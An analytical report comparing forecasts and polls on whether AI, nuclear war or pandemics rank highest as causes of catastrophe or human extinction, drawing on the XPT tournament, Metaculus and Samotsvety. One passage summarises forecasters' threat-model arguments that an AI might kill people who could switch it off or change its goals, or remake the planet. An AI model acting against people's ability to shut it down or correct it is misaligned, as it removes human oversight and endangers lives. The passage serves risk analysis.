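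News can change the public's answers within weeks. YouGov found that the share of Britons choosing nuclear war rose from 43% in January 2022 to 61% just after Russia invaded Ukraine, while the shares choosing other causes hardly changed. The share choosing AI may have risen similarly since the last poll in the table. In September 2026, warnings from current and former employees of the AI company Anthropic made headlines, and its chief executive called for slower development. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes a survey of 2,064 American adults, conducted for Politico that month, in which 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one.

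That poll had no question comparing AI with other hazards, so it cannot show whether AI has moved up the list. YouGov has noted that people say they are more concerned about extinction when a question names a particular cause, so AI looks more prominent in a poll about AI alone than in one that lists several hazards. People who think AI is likely to cause extinction also do not always see it as a priority. In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

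If AI had gained as much since September 2025 as nuclear war did after the invasion of Ukraine, it would now be at about 30% in the American list. That would put it above pandemics and close to climate change, but still about 20 points below nuclear war.

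## A forecasting tournament that asked about both catastrophe and extinction

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a much more careful version of the 2008 Oxford poll. The 169 participants estimated the chance that AI, nuclear weapons and other hazards would each kill more than a tenth of humanity, and the chance that each would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. The superforecasters among them considered nuclear weapons the most likely cause of the first outcome and AI the most likely cause of the second.

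### How the tournament worked

According to Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part in the tournament. The experts included specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology and existential risk in general. The organisers found some of the experts through groups that work on existential risk, and Williams warns that the biology experts, at least, are not representative of their field.

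Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, described the procedure in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged the two kinds of team, and everyone revised again. In the last stage, each team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own a final time. Participants also wrote more than five million words explaining their forecasts.

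The tournament had 59 questions, most of them about nearer-term and smaller events than human extinction. Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the results as the gold standard for estimates of future biological catastrophes, but adds that this does not make them correct.

A "catastrophe" in the tournament meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post about the results, says that probably nothing in recorded history would qualify. It estimates that the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about 20% of the world's population, but over decades. "Extinction" meant a population below 5,000. As in the Oxford poll, an AI takeover that left everybody alive would not count.

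The organisers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, and no one could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. For dates after 2030, they therefore rewarded participants for predicting what the other participants would say, a method known as reciprocal scoring. In an earlier experiment by Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), forecasters working under reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those scored on actual outcomes, and both groups beat a control group with neither incentive. That result is encouraging, but the outcomes in such an experiment arrive much sooner than 2100. The method also rewards people more directly for understanding each other's views than for being right.

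### The superforecasters' ranking at two thresholds

Hadshar gives the superforecasters' median probabilities for the period up to 2100. The last column below shows the conditional extinction probability, which is the second figure divided by the first.

| Hazard | Catastrophe | Extinction | Chance of extinction, given a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
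| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Asteroids and other non-human causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% | 11% |

In the tournament's forecasts, nuclear weapons are almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI is about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. The order reverses because an AI catastrophe is nearly ten times as likely as a nuclear one to end in extinction. Natural pathogens fall even further. They are twenty times as likely as asteroids and the like to kill a tenth of humanity, but less than half as likely to kill everyone. AI is more likely than both kinds of pathogen combined to cause either a catastrophe or extinction.

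The superforecasters' medians imply that 18% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, far below the 100% that the Oxford medians implied for AI disasters that kill a billion people. These percentages are rough because they come from dividing one median by another, and the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other.

The pathogen figures are less reliable than the others. The organisers feared that discussing how pathogens might kill a tenth of humanity would help someone cause such a catastrophe, so they kept those questions out of the main tournament. Participants answered them in surveys before and after it, without debating them or giving written reasons. According to Williams, 73 superforecasters completed the later survey, which supplied the figures above. In the earlier survey, their extinction estimates for both kinds of pathogen were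 about ten times higher. Those estimates would put engineered pathogens somewhere near nuclear weapons in extinction risk, and probably still below AI.

The main tournament included a lower threshold for pathogens. The superforecasters gave a 4% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years, and 3.63% for a natural one. AI would still rank above pathogens at that threshold only if its chance of killing 1% of humanity were above 4%, almost double the figure given for its killing a tenth. It may well rank below them, as it did in the Oxford poll at a million deaths.

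### The ranking by 2030, 2050 and 2100

Participants gave separate forecasts for three dates. These are the superforecasters' medians for the two leading hazards:

| By the end of | Nuclear catastrophe | AI catastrophe | Nuclear extinction | AI extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.5% | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.0001% |
| 2050 | 1.83% | 0.73% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| 2100 | 4% | 2.13% | 0.074% | 0.38% |

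Up to 2030, nuclear weapons rank first on both measures, with a probability fifty times AI's for catastrophe and ten times AI's for extinction. AI ranks first for extinction by 2050, and by a wider margin by 2100, but stays below nuclear weapons for catastrophe throughout. So these forecasters ranked AI first among extinction risks only when the period was long enough for much more powerful systems to arrive.

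The superforecasters' nuclear figures imply a fairly constant risk of catastrophe, 0.05% to 0.06% a year from 2022 to 2100. Their AI figures imply almost no risk before 2030 and about 0.03% a year after that. They also expected later AI catastrophes to be deadlier. Dividing the probability of extinction from AI by the probability of an AI catastrophe gives a conditional extinction probability of 1% for 2030, 4% for 2050 and 18% for 2100.

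It is hard to know how literally to take a figure like 0.0001%, or one in a million. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed to a parallel survey of the public, in which estimates of the chance of extinction were about a million times lower when people gave them as odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that superforecasters and experts were probably less susceptible to this effect, since they are more used to probabilities or had already thought about the subject. Even a much smaller effect could exceed the tenfold gap between AI and nuclear weapons in 2030, though it would matter less for their order if it reduced every hazard's figure in the same proportion.

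### Whether the experts' figures show the same reversal

The experts thought nearly everything more dangerous than the superforecasters did. Taking each hazard's figure from the specialists in that hazard gives these medians for 2100:

| Hazard | Specialists | Catastrophe | Extinction | Chance of extinction, given a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 30 | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Nuclear weapons | 13 | 8% | 0.55% | 7% |
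| Engineered pathogens | 7 | 3% | 1% | 33% |
| Natural pathogens | 7 | 0.85% | 0.01% | 1% |

(One of the 30 AI specialists did not answer the extinction question.)

AI ranks first at both thresholds, so the reversal in first place disappears. Second place does change, from nuclear weapons for catastrophe to engineered pathogens for extinction. That change rests on seven people's forecasts and conflicts with Williams's own summary, in which every group of experts thought pathogens less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause either outcome. The summary may refer to a different comparison, perhaps one in which the same experts judged all the hazards, but AI ranks first in either case.

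In forecasts for 2030, the specialists' ranking was closer to the superforecasters'. Nuclear specialists gave a 1% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by then, while AI specialists gave a 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe. Both groups put the chance of extinction from their own hazard at 0.02%. In forecasts for 2050, AI ranked higher on both measures. AI specialists gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 1.1% chance of extinction from AI, while nuclear specialists gave 3.4% and 0.12% for their own hazard.

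Like the separate surveys of nuclear and AI experts, this table partly compares how worried each profession is. Specialists do not always rate their own subject as more dangerous than outsiders do. In the tournament, nuclear specialists and the other experts both put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 8%. But the nuclear specialists put the chance of nuclear extinction at 0.55%, almost three times the 0.19% from experts in other fields.

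Selection effects probably raised the experts' risk estimates as a group. The tournament report, as quoted in the comments on the institute's announcement, says that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which treats existential risk as a major cause, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. People who doubt that existential risks are real have less reason to finish a four-month tournament about them. This doesn't show that the experts were wrong, but a random sample of AI researchers might have given AI a much smaller lead, or none.

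### Expected deaths on the superforecasters' figures

The superforecasters' forecasts also allow a rough comparison of expected deaths. As with the Oxford figures, subtraction gives the chance of a catastrophe with survivors: 3.926% for nuclear weapons and 1.75% for AI. If such catastrophes kill a share f of humanity on average, the expected share killed by each hazard is:

- Nuclear weapons: 0.074% + 3.926% × f
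- AI: 0.38% + 1.75% × f

The two are equal when f = 0.306 ÷ 2.176, or about 14%. Below that average AI causes more expected deaths, and above it nuclear weapons do. Since f has to be at least 10% by the definition of a catastrophe, AI leads only in the narrow band between 10% and 14%. With a world population of 8 billion, the totals are:

| Average share killed when there are survivors | Expected deaths, nuclear weapons | Expected deaths, AI |
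|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37 million | 44 million |
| 14% | 50 million | 50 million |
| 25% | 84 million | 65 million |
| 50% | 163 million | 100 million |

The average could be below 14% only if most of these catastrophes stopped just past the threshold. So if AI and nuclear weapons are about equally deadly when they leave survivors, nuclear weapons probably rank above AI, though not by a large margin. On the same assumption, AI still ranks well above either kind of pathogen.

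That assumption may be wrong. If an AI catastrophe with survivors killed half of humanity on average, a nuclear one would have to kill 30% to match it in expected deaths. The calculation also leaves out disasters that kill less than a tenth of humanity. A 10% chance of a nuclear war with 100 million dead, for example, would add 10 million expected deaths, more than AI's lead in the first row. Smaller AI disasters would add deaths to AI's total too, but the tournament's figures do not show how many.

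The other weak point is that the calculation treats medians as means. The result is very sensitive to the 0.38% for AI extinction. If the mean were double that and nothing else changed, nuclear catastrophes with survivors would have to kill about 27% of humanity on average to overtake AI. If the mean were below 0.28%, nuclear weapons would lead at any average above the 10% minimum. A figure of 0.28% is well within the range of superforecasters' estimates. Hadshar reports that the 78 who answered a later survey had given a median of 0.225% for AI extinction in the tournament. Their nuclear median may have been lower too, so this doesn't prove that their ranking was different, but a small change in the estimates could remove AI's narrow lead in the first row.

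The same calculation with the superforecasters' 2050 forecasts gives nuclear weapons at least 15 million expected deaths and AI at least 8 million. Nuclear weapons stay ahead whatever the average death toll of catastrophes with survivors, as long as it is the same for both hazards. The superforecasters' figures for 2050 therefore rank AI first for extinction but second for expected deaths. The specialists' figures for 2100 give AI at least 312 million expected deaths and nuclear weapons at least 104 million. Even if AI catastrophes with survivors killed only the minimum, nuclear ones would have to kill 45% of humanity on average to close that gap.

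### Reasons for and against AI killing everyone

Much of the debate was about how anything could kill the last few thousand people. Hadshar collects the arguments from the teams' written summaries. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara, and that peoples without contact with the outside world number about ten thousand, which is already twice the extinction threshold. An AI with some use for the world's factories would have little reason to hunt such people down. Another team argued that a system fighting humanity for control would regard people in remote parts of Papua New Guinea as about as threatening as raccoons, and would leave them alone.

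Other sceptics expected people to fight back. They thought an AI would have to gain control of things like mines, chip supplies and robot factories before it could kill everyone, which would give several heavily armed countries time to notice. Some thought an AI seeking resources would do better to look beyond the Earth, where there are far more.

Participants on the other side argued that an AI would have a motive to remove people who might switch it off or change its goals. This is a reason to expect a great many deaths, but it doesn't answer the point about remote peoples, who couldn't switch it off. The stronger reply was that an AI might kill remote peoples without looking for them, so their isolation wouldn't protect them. One team imagined a system that removes oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding. Another suggested that computers run best in the cold, so an AI might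 cool the planet. A third possibility was a war between AI systems in which humans die as bystanders.

These examples sound far-fetched, and they all assume an AI powerful enough to remake the planet. Participants who expected AI to become that powerful could point to methods nobody has thought of yet, and to the possibility that AI systems will improve themselves faster than people can follow. To those who doubted it, the logistical obstacles seemed decisive.

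For nuclear war to cause extinction, it would also have to kill the last survivors, and there are fewer ways this could happen. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that participants expected the warheads to fall mostly on the Northern Hemisphere, leaving places like isolated Pacific islands untouched. Extinction would then depend on nuclear winter, the cooling that might follow if smoke from burning cities blocked the sun. Some participants thought even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that a global war would. The nuclear specialists' median forecast was twice the superforecasters' for catastrophe but seven times as high for extinction, and the institute suggests that different views of nuclear winter may be the reason. The probability of extinction given a catastrophe was higher for AI, which Astral Codex Ten explains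 by saying that an AI could deliberately go after the survivors, while fallout and viruses can't.

Participants also disagreed about whether AI would reach the first threshold. Their disagreements included whether progress would continue, whether developers could make advanced systems pursue the intended aims, and whether governments would keep such systems away from critical infrastructure. Timing explains part of the gap between the groups. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the experts expected advanced AI by 2046 and the superforecasters by 2060, a smaller difference than their risk estimates would suggest. They disagreed much more about its effects. The AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2 to 3%.

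After the tournament, participants gave new estimates assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined roughly as AI that can cheaply replace all human labour, had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median for human extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. For extinction by 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%. The superforecasters didn't give a new estimate for an AI *catastrophe*, but if it had risen in the same proportion as their estimate for extinction by 2100, it would have passed 9%, well above their 4% for nuclear weapons. Their ranking of nuclear weapons above AI may have depended on doubts about whether AGI would arrive in time.

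Their answers aren't very consistent. If there is an even chance of AGI by 2070, and a 1% chance of extinction if it arrives, the overall chance of extinction should be at least 0.5%, more than double what they said. Their forecast of advanced AI by 2060 seems to imply at least an even chance of AGI by 2070, unless they thought that AGI as the later survey defined it was much harder to build.

### How participants would divide money and researchers

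Before and after the tournament, participants also said how they would divide resources among hazards: an additional $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on preventing catastrophes.

Two groups each answered three questions twice, giving twelve sets of answers. Hadshar reports that AI received the largest share in eleven of them. The exception was the superforecasters' final division of the $50 billion, in which nuclear weapons came first and AI second.

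The superforecasters therefore gave AI the most extra money and researchers while rating a nuclear catastrophe twice as likely. Hadshar suggests that they may have thought others were spending too little on AI. The $50 billion question excludes existing spending, and there they gave nuclear weapons the largest share. The type of harm in each question may also have mattered. The $10,000 was for avoiding existential risks, among which superforecasters ranked AI first, while the $50 billion was for avoiding catastrophic risks, among which they ranked nuclear weapons first. But wording can't be the whole explanation, because the same group gave AI the largest share of the $50 billion before the tournament began.

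The answers show that probabilities alone don't determine how a budget should be divided. Someone can believe that nuclear war is more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe and still choose to spend the next dollar on reducing AI risk.

### How accurate the forecasters have been so far

Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. Some of their short-run predictions can now be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

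Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. These are the average probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Scores reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Scores reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Scores reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
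| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The other questions are evidence against placing more trust in the experts' higher risk estimates. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. As individuals, neither superforecasters nor experts beat a simple rule that assumed existing trends would continue.

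The institute also found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-run risk. The most accurate quarter were not consistently more or less worried than the rest. So the results so far help little in choosing between 0.38% and 3% as the probability of AI extinction.

Forecasters with higher reciprocal scores, which measure how well they predicted other people's forecasts, tended to give lower estimates of AI risk. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure gave AI a 1.82% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 0.088% chance of causing extinction by 2100. That extinction figure is less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters, and only just above the 0.074% that the whole group gave nuclear weapons. Hadshar cautions against making too much of this, because superforecasters outscored the experts by better predicting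 other superforecasters, many of whom they may already have known, and were no better than the experts at predicting experts.

Participants argued for four months, but few changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, since they would not be embarrassed by a wrong forecast for 2100. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. A superforecaster quoted by Astral Codex Ten, who was himself more concerned about AI than most, saw nobody in his part of the tournament with substantial expertise in machine learning and thought the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions.

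The forecasts are now four years old. For AI to overtake nuclear weapons as a catastrophic risk, the superforecasters would have to nearly double their 2.13% figure for AI, assuming their nuclear figure stayed the same. In 2023, Astral Codex Ten roughly updated the AI figure in line with a similar forecast on the prediction platform Metaculus and got 5%, just enough for AI to rank first. But Astral Codex Ten doubted that the superforecasters would move that far, because most of them already expected AGI by 2100 and were sceptical about what it would do. When the institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, most had not changed their minds. AI has advanced a long way since then, so the 2022 ranking on catastrophe may no longer reflect the forecasters' views.

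### Later studies by the same institute

In a later study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. The worried group, all experts, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and hardly changed their minds.

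The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a thousand years. The worried group gave a 40% chance that AI would, in that time, either cause human extinction or cut the population by at least half with a large fall in wellbeing. The sceptics gave 30%, so they too thought AI was very dangerous, but they expected the danger to develop slowly.

The tournament treated AI and pandemics as separate hazards, but the Forecasting Research Institute has also studied how they overlap. Its *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalists. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts thought this risk would increase substantially if large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could pass certain tests of ability.

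Neither study updates the tournament's ranking, because the first concerns AI alone and the second uses a death threshold thousands of times lower. But the second study makes the tournament's separate rows for AI and engineered pathogens harder to interpret. Some participants in 2022 named bioweapons among the ways AI might kill a tenth of humanity, and Williams suggests that the biology experts may have been thinking of pathogens released by an AI when they gave their high figures. The same imagined disaster may therefore have raised the estimates in both rows.

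## Prediction platforms and small forecasting panels

The XPT's forecasts date from 2022, but Metaculus users can revise theirs at any time, so the platform's figures still change. Since 2018, Metaculus has hosted a set of linked questions about disasters before 2100. Tamay Besiroglu, who posts as Tamay, designed them.

Tamay (2018), in *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*, asks whether the world will lose a tenth of its people within any five years. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) takes such a loss as given and asks whether nuclear war will be the cause, with matching questions for AI, biotechnology, climate change or geoengineering, and nanotechnology. Further questions take the cause as given too, and ask whether the loss will reach 95%. For each hazard,

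P(at least 95% die) = P(at least 10% die) × P(this hazard is the cause | at least 10% die) × P(at least 95% die | this hazard kills at least 10%).

A loss of 95% is not extinction. With 8 billion people alive, it could leave 400 million survivors.

The wording also affects which hazard forecasters attribute a catastrophe to. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* quotes the AI question as covering catastrophes "resulting principally from the deployment of some artificial intelligence system(s)", so each forecaster has to decide how to classify a catastrophe caused by a pathogen designed with AI's help.

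### A three-way tie at a tenth of humanity

In October 2022, Grilo multiplied the Metaculus forecasts together to get the chance of each size of loss this century (*Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes*). The first two columns of figures below are his, and the rest are calculated from them.

| Hazard | 10–95% die | Over 95% die | At least 10% die | Chance of passing 95%, given a 10% loss | Expected share of humanity killed |
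|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.40% | 7.20% | 9.6% | 75% | 8.3% |
| Nuclear war | 9.22% | 0.384% | 9.6% | 4% | 5.2% |
| Synthetic biology | 8.74% | 0.864% | 9.6% | 9% | 5.4% |
| Climate and geoengineering | 1.58% | 0.016% | 1.6% | 1% | 0.8% |
| Nanotechnology | 0.538% | 0.422% | 1.0% | 44% | 0.7% |
| Other | 5.67% | 1.69% | 7.4% | 23% | 4.6% |

AI, nuclear war and synthetic biology tie at the 10% threshold. Forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe on that scale at about 32%, and the tie is exact because they gave each of the three hazards the same round 30% chance of being the cause. At the 95% threshold, AI is nineteen times as likely as nuclear war and about eight times as likely as synthetic biology.

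The last column is based on Grilo's assumption that losses are spread evenly within each bracket, so the average loss is 52.5% of humanity in the lower bracket and 97.5% in the upper one. For AI, the expected loss is (2.40% × 52.5%) + (7.20% × 97.5%), or about 8.3% of humanity. With 8 billion people alive, the expected deaths are about 660 million for AI, 430 million for synthetic biology and 420 million for nuclear war.

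AI therefore still ranks first here when smaller catastrophes are counted, and this result depends little on the assumption of an even spread. If AI's figure stayed at 8.3%, nuclear wars in the lower bracket would have to kill an average of 86% of humanity to match it. AI's first-place ranking is much more secure here than under the tournament superforecasters' figures.

Grilo points out that the Metaculus forecasts contradict each other. They put the chance that more than 95% of humanity dies at 4.16% from any cause, but at 7.20% from AI alone. This can happen because different people answer different questions, and nothing forces their answers to agree. If the lower figure is correct and AI accounts for all of it, with AI's total at the 10% threshold unchanged, AI's expected death toll drops to about 6.9% of humanity, which is still the highest. If AI accounts for much less of the 4.16%,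 its lead could disappear.

### From the loss of 95% to extinction

Metaculus's linked questions stop at 95%, so Grilo needed some way to estimate whether the survivors would die out. He used guesses from Rodriguez, in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human*, who calls her work a first step towards understanding the threat. As Grilo quotes them, her guesses about extinction after a disaster are:

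- less than 1 in 10,000 if half of humanity dies, but infrastructure and climate are intact
- 1% to 10% if 90% die, with major infrastructure damage and severe climate change such as nuclear winter
- 10% to 30% if 99.99% die, with extensive infrastructure damage and a temporary change in climate

She thought extinction would become more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, even without damage to infrastructure or climate.

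Grilo took a midpoint of each range and joined the points with straight lines. He then guessed how much damage each hazard would do besides killing people. He assumed that synthetic biology would leave infrastructure and climate intact. He assumed that nuclear war would always damage at least one, and would damage both a third of the time. For AI, he assumed a 25% chance of damage to neither, a 25% chance of damage to both and a 50% chance of damage to only one. His final probabilities of extinction were 2.84% for AI, 0.30% for nuclear war, 0.22% for synthetic biology and 0.01% for climate change.

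The averages Grilo used for the top bracket don't follow from this method. When a disaster damages both infrastructure and climate, his line gives about a 10% chance of extinction at a loss of 95% of the population, and 17% at a loss of 99.99%. The rise from 17% to 100% happens only over the last ten-thousandth of the population. The average across the bracket is therefore about 14%, but he used 55%, halfway between 10% and 100%. For disasters that damage neither, the average should be about 0.2%, but he used 25%.

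Correcting those averages and leaving the rest of Grilo's model unchanged lowers the chance of extinction to about 0.37% for AI, 0.16% for nuclear war and 0.005% for synthetic biology. AI's extinction risk is then a little over twice that of nuclear war, down from more than nine times. Even the corrected nuclear figure is probably too high for a model of this kind, because a third of it comes from wars that kill less than a tenth of humanity. Grilo assumed that each hazard is certain to kill somebody and is as likely to kill 9% of humanity as 1%.

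A bigger problem with applying this model to AI is that Rodriguez was asking whether people could survive the collapse of civilisation, with ruined roads and perhaps a ruined climate. An AI system that had deliberately killed 7.6 billion people might still be there and go on to kill the rest. If it always did, AI's chance of causing extinction would be the full 7.20%, about twenty times the corrected estimate. The Metaculus forecasts do not show which figure is closer to the truth, because the series has no question about what happens to the last 5%.

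### How far the forecasts have moved

Metaculus users have since become much less sure that an AI catastrophe would kill nearly everyone. The table gives their most recent figures, which are from June 2026 for AI and from 2025 for the rest. The last three columns repeat the 2022 calculation, using the 35% chance that forecasters now give for a loss of at least a tenth of humanity from any cause.

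| Hazard | Chance of being the cause | Chance of passing 95%, given a 10% loss | At least 10% die | At least 95% die | Expected share of humanity killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 25% | 30% | 8.8% | 2.6% | 5.8% |
| Biotechnology | 23% | 7% | 8.1% | 0.56% | 4.5% |
| Nuclear war | 22% | 5% | 7.7% | 0.39% | 4.2% |
| Climate and geoengineering | 10% | 1% | 3.5% | 0.04% | 1.9% |

AI still ranks first in every column, but its lead over nuclear war at the 95% threshold has fallen from a factor of nineteen to about seven. This is mainly because the chance that an AI catastrophe passes 95% fell from 75% to 30%. The chance that climate change is the cause rose from 5% to 10%.

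AI's lead at the 10% threshold is too small to be meaningful. In 2025, Metaculus gave a median chance of 28% that AI would be the cause, with a range of 13% to 54%. A fall from the present 25% to 19% would put AI slightly behind biotechnology on expected deaths.

The forecast that AI would kill nearly everyone has been especially unstable. Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series* showed a median of 68% when 226 people had answered. On Tamay's base-question page, the median had fallen to 22% by August 2025 and risen to 30% by late October. New forecasters may have held different views from the earlier ones, or people may now picture AI disasters as the work of criminals and malfunctioning systems rather than a superintelligence, but the medians don't show which explanation is right.

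All these figures treat every forecaster equally. Metaculus has also calculated versions that give more weight to people with good track records, and Tamay (2021), in *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, has published several sets of them. These are from September 2023:

| Hazard | At least 10% die by 2100 | At least 95% die by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 6.16% | 3.39% |
| Nuclear war | 2.86% | 0.06% |
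| Biotechnology | 1.52% | 0.07% |
| Natural pandemics | 0.62% | not given |

Here AI leads clearly at both thresholds. It also led at both in June 2022, though by less, with a 3.06% chance of killing a tenth of humanity against 2.21% for biotechnology and 1.87% for nuclear war. In commentary that seems to describe the February 2021 forecasts, Tamay wrote that nuclear war and engineered pathogens were the most likely causes of a catastrophe and AI by far the most likely cause of near extinction. If the commentary does describe those forecasts, weighted Metaculus forecasts once showed the same reversal as the superforecasters' forecasts in the XPT, but it had disappeared before the tournament began.

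### Whether Metaculus can forecast 2100

A good record on Metaculus mostly comes from questions that resolve within months or a few years. In *A Global Catastrophe This Century*, Tamay accepts that there is little evidence that this skill carries over to forecasts spanning decades. He also warns that people worried about global catastrophes may be more likely to answer these questions and keep their answers up to date. He still thinks combining hundreds of forecasts is among the best cheap methods.

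The scoring system also gives forecasters little reason to try hard. In the comments on Tamay's 2021 post, a forecaster, Linch, quoted a Metaculus user who joked that the best strategy was to give human extinction the lowest possible probability, because you would win points if humanity survived and nobody would care about your score if it didn't. Another commenter, Pablo, replied that this made no sense even as a way to win points. He estimated a chance of around one in 10,000 that a user would be alive in 2100, that Metaculus would still be running, and that the user would still care about the points.

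If some people do forecast this way, they probably make AI look less dangerous than the crowd thinks it is, because most of AI's lead comes from the questions about near extinction. But careless answers could push the figures in either direction. *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk* cites Linch's belief that one of his comments had shifted the community's estimates by about 10%. It concludes that none of the available collections of forecasts looks reliable, though it finds the 2008 Oxford results more reasonable than those from Metaculus or the XPT.

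### The Samotsvety panel on a million deaths in a year

In October 2024, seven forecasters from Samotsvety, a small forecasting group, produced a very different ranking, using a much lower threshold and a shorter period. They estimated the chance that various hazards would cause more than a million direct deaths in any single year of the next ten. Not everyone answered every question.

| Hazard | Panel's estimate | Lowest and highest answers | Simple average of the answers |
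|---|---|---|---|
| War | 23% | 20–40% | 25% |
| Natural pandemic | 22% | 10–30% | 23% |
| Something not on the list | 21% | 15–30% | 21% |
| Third world war (also counted under war) | 12% | 10–40% | 18% |
| AI | 10% | 1–40% | 17% |
| Climate change | 2.5% | 1–5% | 3% |
| Biological weapons | 2.2% | 2–2.5% | 2.2% |

(The panel's detailed notes give 25% for war and 15% for a third world war, instead of the 23% and 12% in its summary.)

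AI ranks behind war and natural pandemics but well ahead of climate change and biological weapons. The six answers for AI were 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. Samotsvety combined them using the geometric mean of the odds, which gives very low answers more influence than a simple average does. Without the 1% answer, the panel's figure would have been about 15%. The simple average of all six, 17%, is closer to the figures for war and pandemics but still below them.

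The rows overlap because the panel counted an event under every heading that fitted. If someone used a biological weapon invented by AI in a third world war, the deaths would count under AI, biological weapons and war. The forecaster who gave AI 40% combined a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years, a 70% chance of a million deaths if it came, and a 20% chance of that many deaths if it didn't. That included wars fought with AI. Another comment shows uncertainty about whether wars caused by AI should count. If some forecasters included such wars and others left them out, part of the wide range reflects different readings of the question.

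Nuclear war has no row of its own. Samotsvety lists it among the things the panel might have forecast if it had had more energy. The nuclear specialists surveyed by Williams and colleagues gave a 5% chance of more than ten million nuclear deaths by 2045, which is about 2.4% per decade at a constant rate. That is well below the panel's 10% for AI, but the panel's threshold was one million deaths. The specialists' figure leaves out nuclear wars that would kill between one and ten million people, so it remains unclear whether nuclear war or AI ranks higher at a million deaths.

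### Why the two rankings differ

A threshold of a million deaths favours hazards that have passed it before. For pandemics, the Samotsvety panel could start from the four in the past hundred years, which would suggest about a 34% chance per decade. Most of the forecasters then lowered that figure for reasons such as better medicine, but even the most optimistic gave 10%. AI has no such record, so someone who doubts that very powerful systems are coming soon can reasonably say 1%. Climate change scores low because the panel counted only direct deaths and required a million of them in one year, while deaths from climate change are spread over many years and are hard to separate from other causes.

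The record of past events is much less help to forecasters at higher death tolls. Samotsvety gave natural pandemics a 22% chance of killing a million people in a year within a decade. In the weighted Metaculus forecasts, natural pandemics have only a 0.62% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, even though that period is several decades longer. For AI, the equivalent figures are 10% and 6.16%. Different people made the two sets of forecasts, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the probability of an AI catastrophe falls much more slowly than that of a natural pandemic as the death toll rises.

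The ten-year limit should also lower AI's rank, but the effect is weaker on Metaculus than in the tournament. Metaculus' *If there is an artificial intelligence catastrophe this century* (2019) has a median date of June 2036 and gives a one-in-four chance of a date by July 2029. Its *If there is a biotechnological or bioengineered organism catastrophe this century* (2019) has a median of March 2052. Combining the AI dates with the current 8.8% for an AI catastrophe gives about a 4% chance of one by mid-2036 and about 2% by July 2029. The XPT superforecasters gave 0.01% by 2030. A short horizon therefore lowers AI's rank only for people who expect dangerous systems to take a long time to arrive.

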